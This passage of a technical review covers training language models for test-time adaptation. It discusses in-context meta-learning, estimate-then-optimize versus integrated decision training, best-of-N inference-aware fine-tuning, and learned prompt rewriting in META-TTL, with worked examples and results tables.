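A language model with its whole context in view can adapt without changing its weights, and ordinary next-token training already prepares it to do so. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why. Suppose that each training sequence comes from a hidden source $\theta$, drawn with probability $P(\theta)$. A network with memory reads the sequence and predicts each symbol before seeing it. The network never learns which source it is reading, so the average loss is lowest when its predictions follow the mixture of all sources:

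$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the sequence so far. The first factor is the probability of each source given that sequence, so the best fixed weights produce predictions that adapt as evidence comes in.

For example, if a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best prediction after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is that the next toss will be heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid much like the grid of possible head and tail counts.

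The mixture also adapts efficiently. Its total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most $\ln(1/P(\theta))$, however long the sequence. With 1,000 equally likely sources, this bound is 6.9. By contrast, the regret bound for gradient steps on convex losses grows with the square root of the sequence length.

This training is effectively end-to-end. In the inner loop, the network updates its memory as it reads. The outer loop scores the predictions made with that memory and sends gradients back through it. The same is true of a Transformer with full attention, whose stored keys and values serve as the memory. The objective we have called naive is naive only when the model makes updates at test time that training leaves out, such as gradient steps on the weights.

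That may be why naive training did so badly in Tandon and colleagues' small network, which had no attention to adapt with. It also suggests that weight updates should help less while a text is still inside the attention window and more after it has left.

The result requires a network that can represent the best predictor, a memory that can hold what matters from the past and starts from the same state each time, and training that reaches the minimum loss. On sequences longer than those in training, accuracy depends on how well the network generalises. Real language models don't fully meet these conditions, so updates may help even within the window, where Tandon and colleagues' method also lowered the loss.

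A network can learn to adapt without anyone designing the tasks. Ortega and colleagues show that a single endless stream of data is enough if the network has finitely many memory states. Some state must then recur repeatedly, and the stretches between its recurrences act as separate training sequences. The drawback is that developers can't easily control what the network learns to adapt to.

### Fitting a model or training on the decision

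Planners in business and engineering face a similar choice between fitting a statistical model to their data and then making the best decision under it, and choosing the model whose decisions would have worked best on the data. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches.

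Suppose a baker loses $9 for each loaf a customer wants and can't have, and $1 for each loaf left over. The best order is the 90th percentile of daily demand. Demand is normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 20 loaves and a mean the baker has to learn. The estimate-first method averages past demand and adds 25.6. The integrated method tries different means and keeps the one whose order would have cost least on past days, which here amounts to ordering the 90th percentile of past demand.

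After 100 days, the order is typically off by 2.0 loaves with the first method and 3.4 with the second. The average uses every day equally, while the percentile depends mostly on the few busiest days. The errors in the order add about 0.18 and 0.51, respectively, to the lowest possible daily cost of 35.1.

If the baker wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 10, estimating first gives an accurate mean but adds only 12.8 to it, and the daily cost rises to 44.4 no matter how much data there is. The integrated method settles on a mean that is 12.8 too high, which cancels the mistake and gives the right order.

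Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a general version. A model family is well-specified if it contains the true distribution, and regret is the expected extra cost of a decision compared with the best one. If the family is well-specified, then for each method, $n$ times the regret approaches a limiting distribution as the sample size $n$ grows. The limit for estimating first is stochastically smaller than the limit for the integrated method, meaning that it is no more likely to exceed any given value. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of an estimate, which maximum likelihood attains in large samples. If the family is misspecified, regret need not vanish as $n$ grows, and the integrated method's limiting regret is no larger than that of estimating first.

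In the example, using the integrated method when the model was right cost 0.33 a day after 100 days, and that amount shrinks with more data. Estimating first with the wrong model cost much more, 9.3 a day, and that cost is permanent.

The theorem for the well-specified case assumes large samples, smooth costs, nearly exact optimisation and a unique set of best parameters. The uniqueness assumption rules out models with more parameters than decision variables. Elmachtoub and colleagues found similar trends in smaller samples in their experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios. Neural networks violate most of the assumptions, so the theorem is at best an analogy for models that adapt at test time.

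The analogy fits few-shot learning fairly well. If the naive and end-to-end objectives have the same minimum, the method with less variance does better, as in the linear tasks of Bai and colleagues. If their minima differ, the end-to-end objective does better with enough data. A statistically correct model is neither necessary nor sufficient for the two minima to agree, though, because a gradient step isn't the best possible response to the information in the model.

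For text, the analogy fails differently. Estimating first gets its advantage from maximum likelihood, and on text both objectives are maximum likelihood, for different models. The naive objective is the average negative log-probability per token under a static model. The end-to-end objective is the same quantity under a model that updates as it reads, since it scores every token before learning from it. If texts really followed the updating model's distribution, the end-to-end objective would, under the usual conditions, be the one with the smallest variance. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer naive training for a language model that will update.

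### Choosing among many attempts

Language models often use more computation at test time through best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers and a program called a verifier scores them and picks the best. Ordinary training rewards the model for one answer at a time, but a model that will get several attempts should vary them.

Suppose one method solves 60 per cent of a set of problems, another solves the remaining 40 per cent, and the model can't tell which method a problem needs. With one attempt, it does best by always using the first method, which solves 60 per cent. Repeating that method on a second attempt solves no more. If the model instead chooses at random on each attempt, picking the first method 60 per cent of the time, two attempts solve 76 per cent on average, but one attempt solves only 52 per cent. As with the starting points for gradient steps, the model that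 does better with the full procedure does worse without it.

In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) train on the reward of the chosen answer. Picking the best answer is a discrete choice, so the outer loop can't differentiate through it. They replace this choice with a formula for the probability that each answer is chosen.

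The formula is exact when every answer is either right or wrong and the verifier makes no mistakes. If one attempt fails with probability $p$, all $N$ fail with probability $p^N$, so a small rise in the success rate of one attempt raises the success rate after selection by $Np^{N-1}$ times as much. With 32 attempts, this factor is about 12 for a problem the model fails 97 per cent of the time, and practically zero for one it fails half the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

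This kind of training raised the accuracy of a Gemma model with 2 billion weights from 26.8 to 30.8 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, when a verifier chose among 32 answers. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 32 rose from 60.0 to 67.0 per cent. The verifier still chose a wrong answer for more than half of the problems that had a correct one, so a better verifier could add far more than the four points gained from matched training.

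*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that the outer loop does not always need to run the test-time procedure. The paper studies training that maximises a reward while penalising the model for straying from its original behaviour. It proves that, for any test-time procedure, ordinary training of this kind gives the best model if the developer first transforms the reward. The transformed reward for an answer is the rate at which the procedure's results would improve if the model gave that answer more often.

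This rate depends on the trained model, so computing it exactly is impractical. Balashankar and colleagues instead replace each answer's reward with the share of the original model's answers that it beats, then apply a fixed function chosen for the procedure. When the models could choose among several answers, the method's win rates against the original model were 3 to 8 per cent better than those of standard training methods. Replacing the rewards with shares also improved some results without best-of-$N$, so matching training to use may not account for the whole gain.

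They applied the same method to attackers who try repeatedly to get a harmful answer and keep the worst one. Here the attacker chooses the procedure and the developer has to guess the number of attempts, so the premise that the developer knows the procedure is weak.

*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) groups both methods under inference-aware training, along with an approach by Sessa and colleagues that trains a model to imitate the best of its own $N$ answers. Their approach trains the model so that a single answer can match the best of several, whereas Chow and colleagues train it to do well when several answers are generated and the best is selected.

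### Learning how to improve in words

An agent that attempts a task repeatedly can learn from its mistakes through text alone. In *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second language model reads the record of each attempt and rewrites the agent's instructions before the next one. Neither model's weights change. The outer loop trains the second model's own instructions, which tell it how to diagnose failures and what advice to write.

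Each training run covers a whole session of three to six attempts, with later attempts counting more towards the score. Another model then reads the session and proposes new instructions, which replace the old ones only if they raise scores on validation tasks. This outer loop needs no gradients and cost $30 to $70 per benchmark.

Unlike most studies of weight updates, this one also includes the same inner loop without the training. The table gives the session scores, out of 1.

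| Tasks | No adaptation | Untrained instructions | Trained instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text games used in training | 0.195 | 0.215 | 0.396 |
| New text games | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.414 |
| Websites used in training, new tasks | 0.563 | 0.567 | 0.693 |
| New websites | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| Airline customer service | 0.450 | 0.633 | 0.717 |
| Retail customer service | 0.425 | 0.558 | 0.700 |
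| Telecoms customer service, not in training | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.583 |

Adaptation without training achieved between 3 and 69 per cent of the full gain, depending on the tasks, and did best on customer service. The instructions probably didn't just store solutions, since there were also gains on new games and websites. They contained general rules, such as checking whether the agent had ignored the earlier advice before concluding that the advice was wrong.

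The untrained version had no outer loop, so it isn't quite the naive arm. A closer equivalent would train the agent's instructions for a single attempt and then let the agent adapt. The quality of the outer loop also mattered. On a second model, with only 4 billion weights, the trained instructions raised the score on new games from 0.168 to 0.232, while training the model's weights with reinforcement learning reached 0.174 and used more than five times as many sessions.

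Lou and colleagues also compared agents that update their weights during the games, using a model with 8 billion weights. Without updates, it scored 0.084 on the games used in training and 0.094 on new ones. Fine-tuning it during the session gave 0.116 and 0.092. Adding MAML gave 0.122 and 0.157, but the whole advantage on new games came from Zork 3, where the score rose from 0.095 to 0.405. On the other two new games, the model scored lower with MAML than without it, including a zero on one of them.
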